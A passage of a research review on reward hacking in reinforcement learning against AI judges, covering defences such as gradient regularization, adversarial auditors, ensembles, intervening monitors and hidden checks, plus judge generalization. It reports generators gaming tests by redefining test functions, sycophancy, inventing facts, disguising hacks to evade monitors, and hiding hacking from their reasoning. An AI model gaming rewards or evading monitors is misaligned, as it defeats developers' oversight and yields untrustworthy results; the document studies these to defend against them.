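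| Regularization | 0.5B, exact check | 0.5B, judge's score | 1.5B, exact check | 1.5B, judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 3.0 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| None | 52.1 | 20.7 | 72.9 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 24.2 | 72.4 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2 | 41.0 | 75.7 | 67.8 |

Without regularization, training against the judge left the larger generator almost unable to solve the problems. The KL penalty prevented this collapse but helped the smaller generator little, and it lowered the smaller generator's score by eight points when the exact check was the reward. Gradient regularization gave the best result in every column, but the judge was still a worse reward than the exact check. The results for the larger generator come from single runs.

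A related method is to periodically reset the KL penalty's reference model to the current generator. In a summarization test with a gold-standard reward model, resets raised a 1-billion-parameter generator's win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, and weakening the penalty did not produce the same gain. Late in each phase between resets, the gradient and the training reward model's error on the generator's outputs both shrank. Resets made no difference for one of the four generators tested.

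Gradient regularization might favour some exploits, because scores can be wrong even where the reward is flat. An exploit that works in many different wordings, as the Llama generator's invented rules did, could lie on a broad plateau of undeserved reward. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this risk but did not observe any such plateaus. Their mathematical argument also assumes that outputs vary continuously, which text does not, and their largest generator had only 3 billion parameters.

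### Training the judge on exploits

A developer who knows of an exploit can label examples of it as bad and retrain the judge. This worked well against the empty answers that Zhao and colleagues studied. But when Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that a generator was exploiting, the generator switched to another within 20 steps. The developer therefore has to find exploits before the generator learns to use them.

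*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses two models to automate the search for exploits. The Hacker is a language model that learns to get high scores from a frozen scalar reward model. The Auditor is a small classifier that learns to detect the Hacker's exploits, and the Hacker loses reward when the Auditor detects one.

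The Auditor reads the reward model's internal activations instead of the text. Its examples of genuine answers are ones that people preferred. Its examples of exploits are Hacker answers that meet two conditions. They score higher than the preferred answer to the same prompt, and their activations differ from the rejected answer's in a different direction from the one in which the preferred answer's activations differ.

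The team then freezes the Auditor and trains the actual generator with the reward

gated reward = R · A^γ

where R is the reward model's score, A is the Auditor's probability that the answer is genuine, and γ sets the severity. Among answers with very high scores, genuine ones averaged R = 0.91 and A = 0.89, and exploits averaged R = 0.89 and A = 0.21. With γ = 2, these averages give gated rewards of 0.72 and 0.04. (The formula needs positive scores, since multiplying a negative score by a small number would raise it.) GPT-4, which read only the text, separated the two groups less clearly, with averages of 0.78 and 0.34. The reward model's activations thus contained information about exploitation that was missing from its score.

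The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent except for helpfulness. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means exploiting visible tests instead of solving the problem.

| Defence | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Code gaming | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 34.1 | 44.8 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
| None | 67.6 | 79.2 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
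| KL penalty | 53.8 | 70.1 | 43.7 | 34.8 |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8 | 66.9 | 40.6 | 36.5 |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1 | 70.4 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| Auditor | 36.4 | 78.6 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers reduced exploitation, but the Auditor reduced it further with almost no loss of helpfulness. Beigi and colleagues call retraining a one-time fix that a generator can eventually get around. A generator could also learn to get around the Auditor, which stays frozen during the generator's training too. The researchers expect the Auditor to keep working because an ordinary generator, unlike the Hacker, isn't trained to evade it.

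An Auditor also works best on the kinds of exploit it was trained on. Auditors trained on either sycophancy or overlong answers scored 0.75 to 0.77 at detecting the other, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Transfer to or from code gaming scored only 0.55 to 0.62. Training the Hacker on code gaming alone raised its sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, so hacking skill transferred too. All these reward models were scalar, so it is unknown whether exploits would show up as clearly in the activations of a judge that writes a long assessment.

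### Using several judges

An ensemble combines the scores of several judges, usually by averaging them. This cancels errors that differ between judges but not the errors they share. If each of n judges has errors with variance v, and the errors of any two have correlation c, the variance of the average's error is

v · (c + (1 − c) / n)

If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five judges reduces the error variance from v to 0.6v, and no number of judges can bring it below 0.5v. Training makes the shared errors matter more, because the generator gains most from outputs that all the judges overrate. In Beigi and colleagues' comparison, averaging reward models lowered sycophancy by 18 points but reduced helpfulness by 12. They also tested searching for exploits by looking for disagreement between reward models. This missed many exploits, which they attribute to biases the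 models had learned from the same training data.

### Updating the judge during training

Developers can retrain the judge at intervals on newly labelled outputs from the current generator. This deals with new exploits as they appear, but the labels are expensive, and they help only if the labeller recognizes the exploit. If the language model used to train the judge also labels the new outputs, it can pass on the same mistakes. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang and colleagues warn that a generator and a judge that keep adapting to each other may settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

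Beigi and colleagues had two problems when they updated their Auditor against the Hacker. If the Auditor improved too quickly, the Hacker could no longer learn from its feedback, so after a warm-up period the team updated the Auditor only when the Hacker was fooling it. The Auditor could also forget earlier exploits, so the team stored old ones and mixed them into each update. A judge trained only on the latest outputs could similarly become vulnerable again to exploits it once detected.

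### Monitors that intervene

A developer can keep the judge unchanged and add a monitor, a separate model that looks for hacking and changes the reward when it finds any. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested monitors on Qwen3-4B in tasks with known loopholes. In the main task, the generator wrote code and could get full marks by redefining the function that ran the tests.

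The team used two monitors: Qwen3-235B, prompted to judge each response without reasoning first, and a probe, a small network that takes the generator's activations as input. They set the monitors' thresholds to flag about 5% of honest responses and penalized every flagged response. Most runs still ended in reward hacking.

Generators trained with the judge learned to make their hacks look legitimate. An explanation followed the code in 29% of hacks, and 21% printed labelled test cases, compared with 5% for each in unmonitored runs.

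The rewards in this task show how such disguises defeat a monitor that was accurate before training. Passing the tests earned 3 points, code that compiled earned 0.5, and being flagged by the monitor subtracted 3. If the monitor catches 90% of hacks, a hack earns 3.5 − 0.9 · 3 = 0.8 points on average. An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time, so if the monitor wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, they earn an average of 0.35 · 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 · 3 = 1.25 points. Honest attempts therefore earn more than hacks until the generator disguises its hacks so well that the monitor catches fewer than 75% of them.

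Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors with random errors by flipping some of the true labels. At 70% and 90% accuracy, the simulated monitors matched or beat real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. Random errors have no pattern that a generator can learn, so the kind of errors a monitor makes can matter more than the number.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues more generally that whenever a violation earns more reward than compliance, even after expected penalties, optimization can favour violations that escape detection. Further training can then reduce safety, because the generator gets better at evading the monitor. Baum's argument is an analysis of incentives, but the results of Wong and colleagues' coding runs are consistent with it.

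The team varied the intervention to see what helped.

Weak or rare penalties did not stop the hacking, and strong ones suppressed it better but encouraged evasion. When the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and twice the usual size, 40% of runs ended with the model giving wrong answers that achieved only a low probe score.

**Dropping flagged responses** from training, instead of penalizing them, gives the generator less information about the monitor. When the monitor was a probe, this stopped the generator from shifting its activations to avoid detection, although hacks the probe had never recognized could still spread. Dropping responses did not help with the judge.

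More capable judges lost less accuracy during training, although all four judges tested were about equally accurate beforehand. Written reasoning made Qwen3-235B more accurate at the end of training but made GLM 5.1 less accurate, apparently because GLM 5.1 was more easily misled by comments that justified the hack.

**Easier problems.** Without a monitor, all runs on hard problems ended in hacking, compared with 60% of runs on easy ones. This agrees with Lyu and colleagues' finding that correct answers compete with exploits as ways to earn reward.

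Wong and colleagues then combined a lower threshold, easier problems and a more capable judge in two other tasks. In a medical chat, the generator could get partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. The improved set-up cut this behaviour by 23 percentage points, to the level of a generator trained without the loophole, without reducing performance. In a biography task, a reward for detail encouraged the generator to invent facts. The original judge had no effect on this hacking, but the improved set-up reduced it by 86 points. Probes reduced it by only 9 points.

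These conditions favour a monitor, since the researchers knew each loophole and had examples for setting the thresholds. In open-ended writing, researchers may not know what the hack will look like.

### Why a second language model is a weak check

Many projects test for reward hacking by having another language model score the generator's outputs. Wong and colleagues measured how independent such a judge is from the monitor used in training. In three runs trained with Qwen3-235B as the monitor, its accuracy fell by 43 points. On the same outputs, the accuracy of three judges from other developers, which weren't used in training, fell by 30 to 34 points. Most of the loss in accuracy seems to have carried over to these judges, though the estimates are imprecise with only three runs (the interval for GLM 5.1, one of the judges, is 12 to 48 points).

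Language models learn from much of the same text and often from one another's outputs, so if one accepts an explanation, others are likely to accept it too. Suppose three judges each accept a certain bad output 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three accept it only 2.7% of the time, but if they share the flaw, the figure can be as high as 30%. Agreement between judges mainly rules out exploits that work on only one of them, and the Llama generator's invented rules also worked on GPT-4.1.

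### Hidden checks and early stopping

A check is more informative if it fails in different ways from the judge. Depending on the task, it could be a program, an answer key or a group of people who don't know which version of the generator they are rating. In the GSM8K experiment, the exact check revealed the collapse while the judge's scores were still rising. The check should not be part of the reward, because the generator would otherwise learn to exploit its flaws too. Using the same check to choose among many checkpoints also somewhat favors those that exploit its flaws, so a developer needs fresh prompts for the final evaluation.

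People can rate a small sample of outputs at regular intervals during training. If their ratings fall while the judge's scores rise, the developer can stop training and return to an earlier version of the model. How often to check depends on the exploit. In Beigi and colleagues' runs, sycophancy made the reward diverge from true performance only after long training, while code gaming caused an early and abrupt collapse.

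Developers can detect some warning signs of reward hacking without labels. For example, the size of the gradient rose when hacking began in the GSM8K run, and recording it takes almost no extra computation. However, the gradient might stay small if the generator has found a broad region where the undeserved reward is nearly constant.

Stopping training early limits the damage from reward hacking but doesn't help the generator improve further. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter assistant and stopped every run early, its win rate against reference answers was 44.2% without regularization, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with gradient regularization. GPT-4.1-nano both supplied the training preferences and judged these answers, so the comparison is not a fully independent check.

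### Keeping penalties away from the generator's reasoning

Generators that reason often describe their shortcuts openly in their reasoning, which helps detect reward hacking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which training put direct pressure on this reasoning.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures showing that open talk of hacking, measured by the terms the model used, fell by 61% during training. But solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If hacking overall also increased by 26%, silent hacks became about four times as common. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which Google takes as evidence that the direct pressure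 caused the drop.

This result suggests that a judge should penalize a hack based only on what appears in the output. If the reasoning reveals a loophole, the developer can fix it or stop the run. Even dropping outputs because of their reasoning would put some pressure on the model to hide its hacks, since training could then reinforce only the hacks that the model hadn't mentioned.

But hiding the reasoning from the judge does not guarantee that the reasoning stays honest. Wong and colleagues cite research in which monitors that read only the outputs may also have led models to obscure their reasoning. Baum argues that optimization can favour reasoning that rationalizes whatever earns the most reward, even if the reward does not depend directly on the reasoning.

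### What each defence needs

| Defence | Access to the judge | Labels | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Scores only | None | Low; runs a reference model |
| Gradient regularization | Scores only | None | Low; a second gradient per update |
| Training on known exploits | Weights | Examples of the exploits | One retraining of the judge |
| Adversarial auditing | Internal activations | Preference pairs, checked for quality | Training a Hacker and an Auditor |
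| Ensemble | Scores from each judge | None, if the judges exist | One more assessment per output for each added judge |
| Updating the judge | Weights | New labels throughout training | Repeated retraining |
| Monitor | None, but a probe needs the generator's activations | Examples for training a probe or setting a threshold | One more assessment per output |
| Hidden check | None | Human ratings, an answer key or a program | Low; a sample at intervals |
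| Early stopping | None | Those of the check it relies on | None; shortens the run |

A developer who uses a commercial model as the judge usually can't retrain it or read its activations, which rules out auditing and updating. Ensembles take more compute with a reasoning judge, because every member has to write its own assessment of every output. Gradient regularization and a small hidden check are both feasible under these limits. They complement each other because human raters could notice a plateau of undeserved reward that gradient regularization would leave in place.

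## How well reasoning judges carry over to new tasks

Developers rarely have labelled examples of everything a judge will have to score. The material can differ from the judge's training data in four ways:

- The prompts are new, but the task is familiar.
- The task or medium is new, for instance when a judge of images has to score video.
- The outputs come from a stronger generator, so their flaws are rarer and harder to spot.
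- Training against the judge has produced outputs that an ordinary generator would almost never write or draw.

Most benchmarks test a judge on new prompts. Reinforcement learning also depends on how it scores the unusual outputs that training produces.

### New prompts and new wording

Judges usually keep part of their accuracy when the prompts change. The Mistral judge trained with REAL had a correlation of 0.93 with the reference scores on the test set from the same source as its training data, but averaged only about 0.59 on the other three test sets. Some of that drop may come from harder test sets or different scoring standards. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller drop for a scalar judge of images trained on a single preference dataset. The judge correctly predicted 66.3% of held-out preferences from that dataset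 and 63.2% from another.

Such figures don't reveal whether a judgment would survive a change that leaves the quality of the answers the same. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, tested this on 26 reward models for text. For each pair of answers, they used the Bradley-Terry formula to compute the model's confidence in the preferred one, M, and computed it again, as M′, after altering the prompt or the answers. With Δ = M − M′ as the loss of confidence, they measured

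effect size = mean(Δ) / std(Δ)

If confidence falls by 0.05 on average and the drops have a standard deviation of 0.10, the effect size is 0.5. To test whether chance could explain the fall, a program randomly flips the signs of the drops many times and counts how often the result is at least as extreme as the observed one. A model fails the audit if the fall is statistically significant and the effect size exceeds a margin the developer chooses.

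The table counts the models that lost a significant amount of confidence on the chat questions of RM-Bench, a reward-model benchmark.

| Alteration | Applied to | Models affected, of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks or other emphasis | Prompt | 2 |
| Extra spaces around punctuation | Prompt | 3 |
| Typing errors | Prompt | 11 |
| Random username at the end | Prompt | 12 |
| Random web link at the end | Prompt | 13 |
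| Longer, more detailed version | Answers | 4 |
| Markdown formatting | Answers | 9 |
| Translation, expansion and Markdown together | Answers | 11 |
| Synonyms for key words | Answers | 20 |
| Translation into another language | Answers | 22 |

Only four models had no significant loss in any row. The models were much steadier on mathematics and code than on chat and safety questions. A model can lose confidence and still prefer the right answer, so a loss is not always a mistake. Swapping in synonyms or translating can also make an answer worse, which would justify some loss.

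Three of the 26 were general language models that wrote a short explanation before choosing an answer, and 21 were scalar models. Translation had an effect size of 0.14 to 0.24 on the three language models, compared with a median of 0.47 for the scalar models. Reasoning might explain the difference, but so might the language models' instructions, which told them to ignore language, formatting and length. Scalar models can't be given such instructions. The measure may also favour the language models, because a judge's confidence tends to be close to 0 or 1 after it writes an explanation. The few verdicts that flip then produce a large standard deviation, which lowers the effect size. The multilingual tests by Jayarao and colleagues are better evidence that reasoning helps across languages, because thinking raised a judge's accuracy in all 23 language varieties. They don't show that a judge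 would reach the same verdict on an answer in every language.

Zang and colleagues also tested whether the audit predicts training results. They used five low-risk and five high-risk reward models to train two Llama-3-8B generators each, one under normal conditions and one with altered prompts and restyled answers. GPT-5 then compared the two generators' answers and was told to ignore style. The higher a reward model's risk, the less often the generator trained under altered conditions won (a rank correlation of −0.881).

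The result is less general than the correlation suggests. Choosing models from both ends of the scale tends to strengthen a correlation, and the team used the same chat data for the audit and the training. The win rate measures only how much the alterations hurt, so a reward model that produced equally poor generators under both conditions would look robust. The restyled answers came from instructions to the generator, so the experiment provides little evidence about exploits that a generator finds on its own.

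### From images to video

UnifiedReward-Think, a judge that compares pairs of outputs, at first appears to have learned to reason about one medium and carried that reasoning over to others. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained it in three stages, described in *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*.

1. The judge learned to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning on 5,000 examples from image generation. The team kept only reasoning that led to the right verdict.
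2. It then wrote its own assessments for four tasks: judging generated images, generated videos, answers to questions about images, and answers to questions about videos. The team trained it on the assessments with correct verdicts.
3. GRPO trained it on the comparisons it had got wrong, with one point for the right verdict and one for the right format.

The preference data contained about 43,000 comparisons of generated images, 16,000 of generated videos, 30,000 of answers about images and 17,000 of answers about videos. The data therefore covered every task tested, and only the benchmarks were held out. The starting model, UnifiedReward, could already judge all four tasks without long reasoning.

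The table gives accuracy in percent, leaving out ties for generated images and videos. VLRewardBench tests judgments of answers about images.

| Version | VLRewardBench | GenAI-Bench, images | GenAI-Bench, video | VideoGen-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward | 67.5 | 70.9 | 77.2 | 79.3 |
| After stage 1 | 66.9 | 68.6 | 75.3 | 76.8 |
| After stage 2 | 72.1 | 72.0 | 78.9 | 79.7 |
| After stage 3 | 73.8 | 72.5 | 82.3 | 80.5 |
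| After stage 3, answering without reasoning | 73.1 | 71.9 | 81.6 | 79.9 |
| UnifiedReward with GRPO only, no reasoning | 69.0 | 71.3 | 78.4 | 79.5 |

Only stage 1 tests transfer from images to the other tasks, and training in that stage lowered accuracy on all four benchmarks, including the one for generated images. The format did carry over, since after training on reasoning about images alone, the judge could write structured assessments of videos. Enough of these were correct to serve as training data for stage 2. Accuracy improved only after the judge had also trained on the other tasks.

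The last row comes closest to a controlled test of reasoning. Both judges started from the same model, and the one that learned to reason improved more on every benchmark. But the other judge also skipped the first two stages, so the difference isn't due to reasoning alone. After training, the reasoning judge scored only 0.6 to 0.7 points lower when it gave its judgment directly, so writing out the assessment contributed little at the time of judging.

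A judge can fail on a familiar task when only the form of the verdict changes. UnifiedReward-Think had learned only to compare pairs, but GRPO normally requires a score for each image. When Su and colleagues prompted it for such scores, the scores predicted 53.6% of human preferences, where guessing gives 50%. The older UnifiedReward, which had also trained on single ratings, reached 60.0%.

An average can also mislead, as with DeepSeek-GRM, which beat a scalar model overall but trailed it on tasks with checkable answers.

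### What a visual judge loses when it learns preferences

A judge can handle an unfamiliar task only if it still has the general abilities the task requires. Su and colleagues found that training on preferences can damage these abilities. They gave a model one image and two captions, such as "a mug on the left of a plate" and "a mug on the right of a plate", and checked which caption it scored higher. Because the image is the same, its beauty cannot affect which caption scores higher.

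HPSv3, the scalar judge that, when exploited, produced photorealistic pictures regardless of the requested style, averaged 76.5% on these tests. The vision-language model it was built from averaged 89.4% before preference training. The team reproduced this drop with a smaller model, Qwen3-2B, and then tried to prevent it.

Ordinary preference data pair two images for one prompt, and people may choose an image because it is prettier, because it matches the prompt better, or both. The team therefore converted existing datasets of visual questions into pairs with one image x and two captions, one correct (c₊) and one wrong (c₋). If a score consists of a part that depends only on the image, b(x), and a part that depends on how well the caption fits, f(x, c), the difference that the Bradley-Terry loss uses is

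(b(x) + f(x, c₊)) − (b(x) + f(x, c₋)) = f(x, c₊) − f(x, c₋)

The image-only part cancels, so the judge can reduce its loss only by matching captions to images more accurately. These pairs made up 24% of the new training data. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | Before training | Preferences only | Preferences and caption pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | 55.3 | 66.3 | 66.3 |
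| Visual tests, average | 85.4 | 78.4 | 85.3 |
| Same words, different arrangement (Winoground) | 75.9 | 66.8 | 71.6 |
| Positions (WhatsUp) | 91.2 | 73.2 | 92.2 |
| Relations between objects (CV-Bench) | 87.3 | 78.9 | 74.5 |
| Counting (CV-Bench) | 60.4 | 59.0 | 71.7 |
| Counting (CountBench) | 82.8 | 82.9 | 90.2 |

The added pairs brought the average almost back to its original level, although not every ability recovered. They raised counting accuracy, which preference training had hardly affected in this model, well above its starting point, but accuracy on CV-Bench's relations test fell further. With a different base model, SmolVLM2, the same data recovered 4.2 of the 6.7 points lost.

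Changing fewer of the model's weights reduced forgetting only slightly. Training the model's probability of "yes" instead of a new scalar layer preserved most of its visual ability but made its preference predictions about two points less accurate. This suggests that judges that keep a language model's normal output may forget less, but Su and colleagues did not train any judge that writes out its reasoning.

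### Expert judgment

Judging research proposals is a harder test, because experts often disagree and nobody can quickly check who is right. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had AI safety researchers score proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each set separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The team kept only judgments the researchers were strongly confident in, and only pairs of proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale, which left 92 pairs.

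The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' preferred proposal in 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. The human estimate comes from comparing the labels with the scores of researchers from the other discussion pair, using one randomly chosen researcher's score for each proposal. The estimate is 83% for the 50 pairs of proposals in which the same researcher scored both.

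With so few pairs, each model's result has a margin of error of about ten points, so even 60% is hard to distinguish from guessing. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although both were among the best on general tests of AI agents. Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to pay too much attention to how directly each proposal addressed it.

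The test conditions may understate what both researchers and models can do. A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement estimated that researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 used few tokens and had no web search. The researchers could also revise their scores after a discussion, and agreement between them rose from 53% before discussion to 68% afterwards for judgments made with strong confidence.

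These models were general-purpose, and training on expert labels might help. *TIGER* (2026) reports on reward models, all trained from Qwen3.8-27B, that each learned one researcher's taste in research ideas. Two of the researchers were people, listed as PhD 1 and PhD 2, and the other three were language models in the same role. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each reward model agreed with the two people.

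| Source of the training labels | Agreement with PhD 1 | Agreement with PhD 2 |
|---|---|---|
| PhD 1 | 76.6 | 74.6 |
| PhD 2 | 74.7 | 80.0 |
| Terra | 67.1 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 | 60.5 | 53.0 |
| Haiku | 54.4 | 45.8 |

A reward model trained on one person's labels predicted the other person's choices almost as well as one trained on that person's own labels. Reward models trained on language models' labels predicted people's choices much less well, although the one trained on Gemini's labels predicted Haiku's choices more than 90% of the time, and vice versa. This is a small test, with only two people. But many reasoning judges learn from another language model's verdicts, and on a task like this one, they could agree closely with that model but poorly with experts.

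### Outputs of stronger generators

A judge that spots missing objects in a weak generator's images may be less useful with a stronger generator that rarely omits them. Su and colleagues had several reward models choose the best of 50 images from two generators, SD-Turbo and the stronger FLUX.1-Schnell. The table gives the percentage of chosen images that passed GenEval, which tests counting, colours and positions.

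| Reward model | SD-Turbo | FLUX.1-Schnell |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.3 | 75.7 |
| HPSv2 | 57.9 | 71.8 |
| PickScore | 60.0 | 71.6 |
| VQAScore | 61.1 | 75.3 |
| ImageReward | 61.2 | 74.9 |
| UnifiedReward | 62.0 | 74.5 |
| HPSv3 | 62.4 | 75.5 |
| Su and colleagues' judge | 64.5 | 78.1 |

CLIP, an early model for matching images with text, came last on the weaker generator, SD-Turbo, and second on the stronger one, FLUX, although several of the FLUX scores are close together. PickScore was less useful on FLUX, where choosing from 50 images instead of four improved its result by only 1.5 points, compared with seven for SD-Turbo. A ranking of judges on one generator's outputs therefore may not hold for another generator.

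The judge trained with caption pairs led on both generators, and by about four points on a third, SANA. On BAGEL, which started from a higher level, it roughly tied with HPSv3. A good judge has less room to show an advantage when most images are already correct, so a smaller lead doesn't necessarily mean the judge has become less accurate.

None of these reward models writes long reasoning before its score. In tests by Tu and colleagues, all four judges of text accepted far more wrong answers when they also read a strong model's reasoning, which is a reason for caution. But a judge can still be useful for a good generator, since training with RationalRewards improved Qwen-Image, the strongest of its three image generators, by about four points. That result doesn't measure how the judge's error rate changes as generators improve, which would require human labels for outputs from weak and strong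 generators on the same prompts. *TASTE* indicates that a judge can also fail at a task when the generator is not stronger than the judge, because its judges include models newer than the one that wrote the proposals.

### Outputs that training produces

No dataset can cover every output a generator might produce during training. Pan and colleagues note that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 500 tokens, and preference data contain only a tiny fraction of them.

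The experiments with caption pairs show that other tests can reveal little about how well a judge will work in reinforcement learning. Su and colleagues trained SD-3.5-Medium using two versions of their judge, one with caption pairs and one without. Both versions had scored 66.3% at predicting human preferences. The version without caption pairs was only slightly worse at choosing among finished images from four generators, and not in every case. In reinforcement learning, however, using that version lowered the generator's GenEval score from about 46% at step 10 to 39% at step 50, while using the version with caption pairs raised it to 61.5%. SANA also improved only with the version that had caption pairs.

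The training prompts came from a different collection than GenEval's, so the improvement also carried over to new prompts. However, the run lasted only fifty steps, which is too short to show whether the better judge would remain reliable under longer optimization. In the text experiments of Liu, Yu and colleagues, some exploits took hundreds of steps to spread, and a judge's accuracy on fixed answers poorly predicted whether the generators would exploit it.

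Held-out benchmarks show that trained judges can keep much of their accuracy on new prompts for familiar tasks, although changes in wording can reduce their confidence. UnifiedReward-Think shows that one judge can learn several media if it trains on all of them, which is a weaker result than transfer to a medium it has never judged. The case for using reasoning judges as general-purpose rewards depends on high benchmark averages also holding for unfamiliar tasks, better generators and outputs optimized against the judge, but the averages do not measure any of these.
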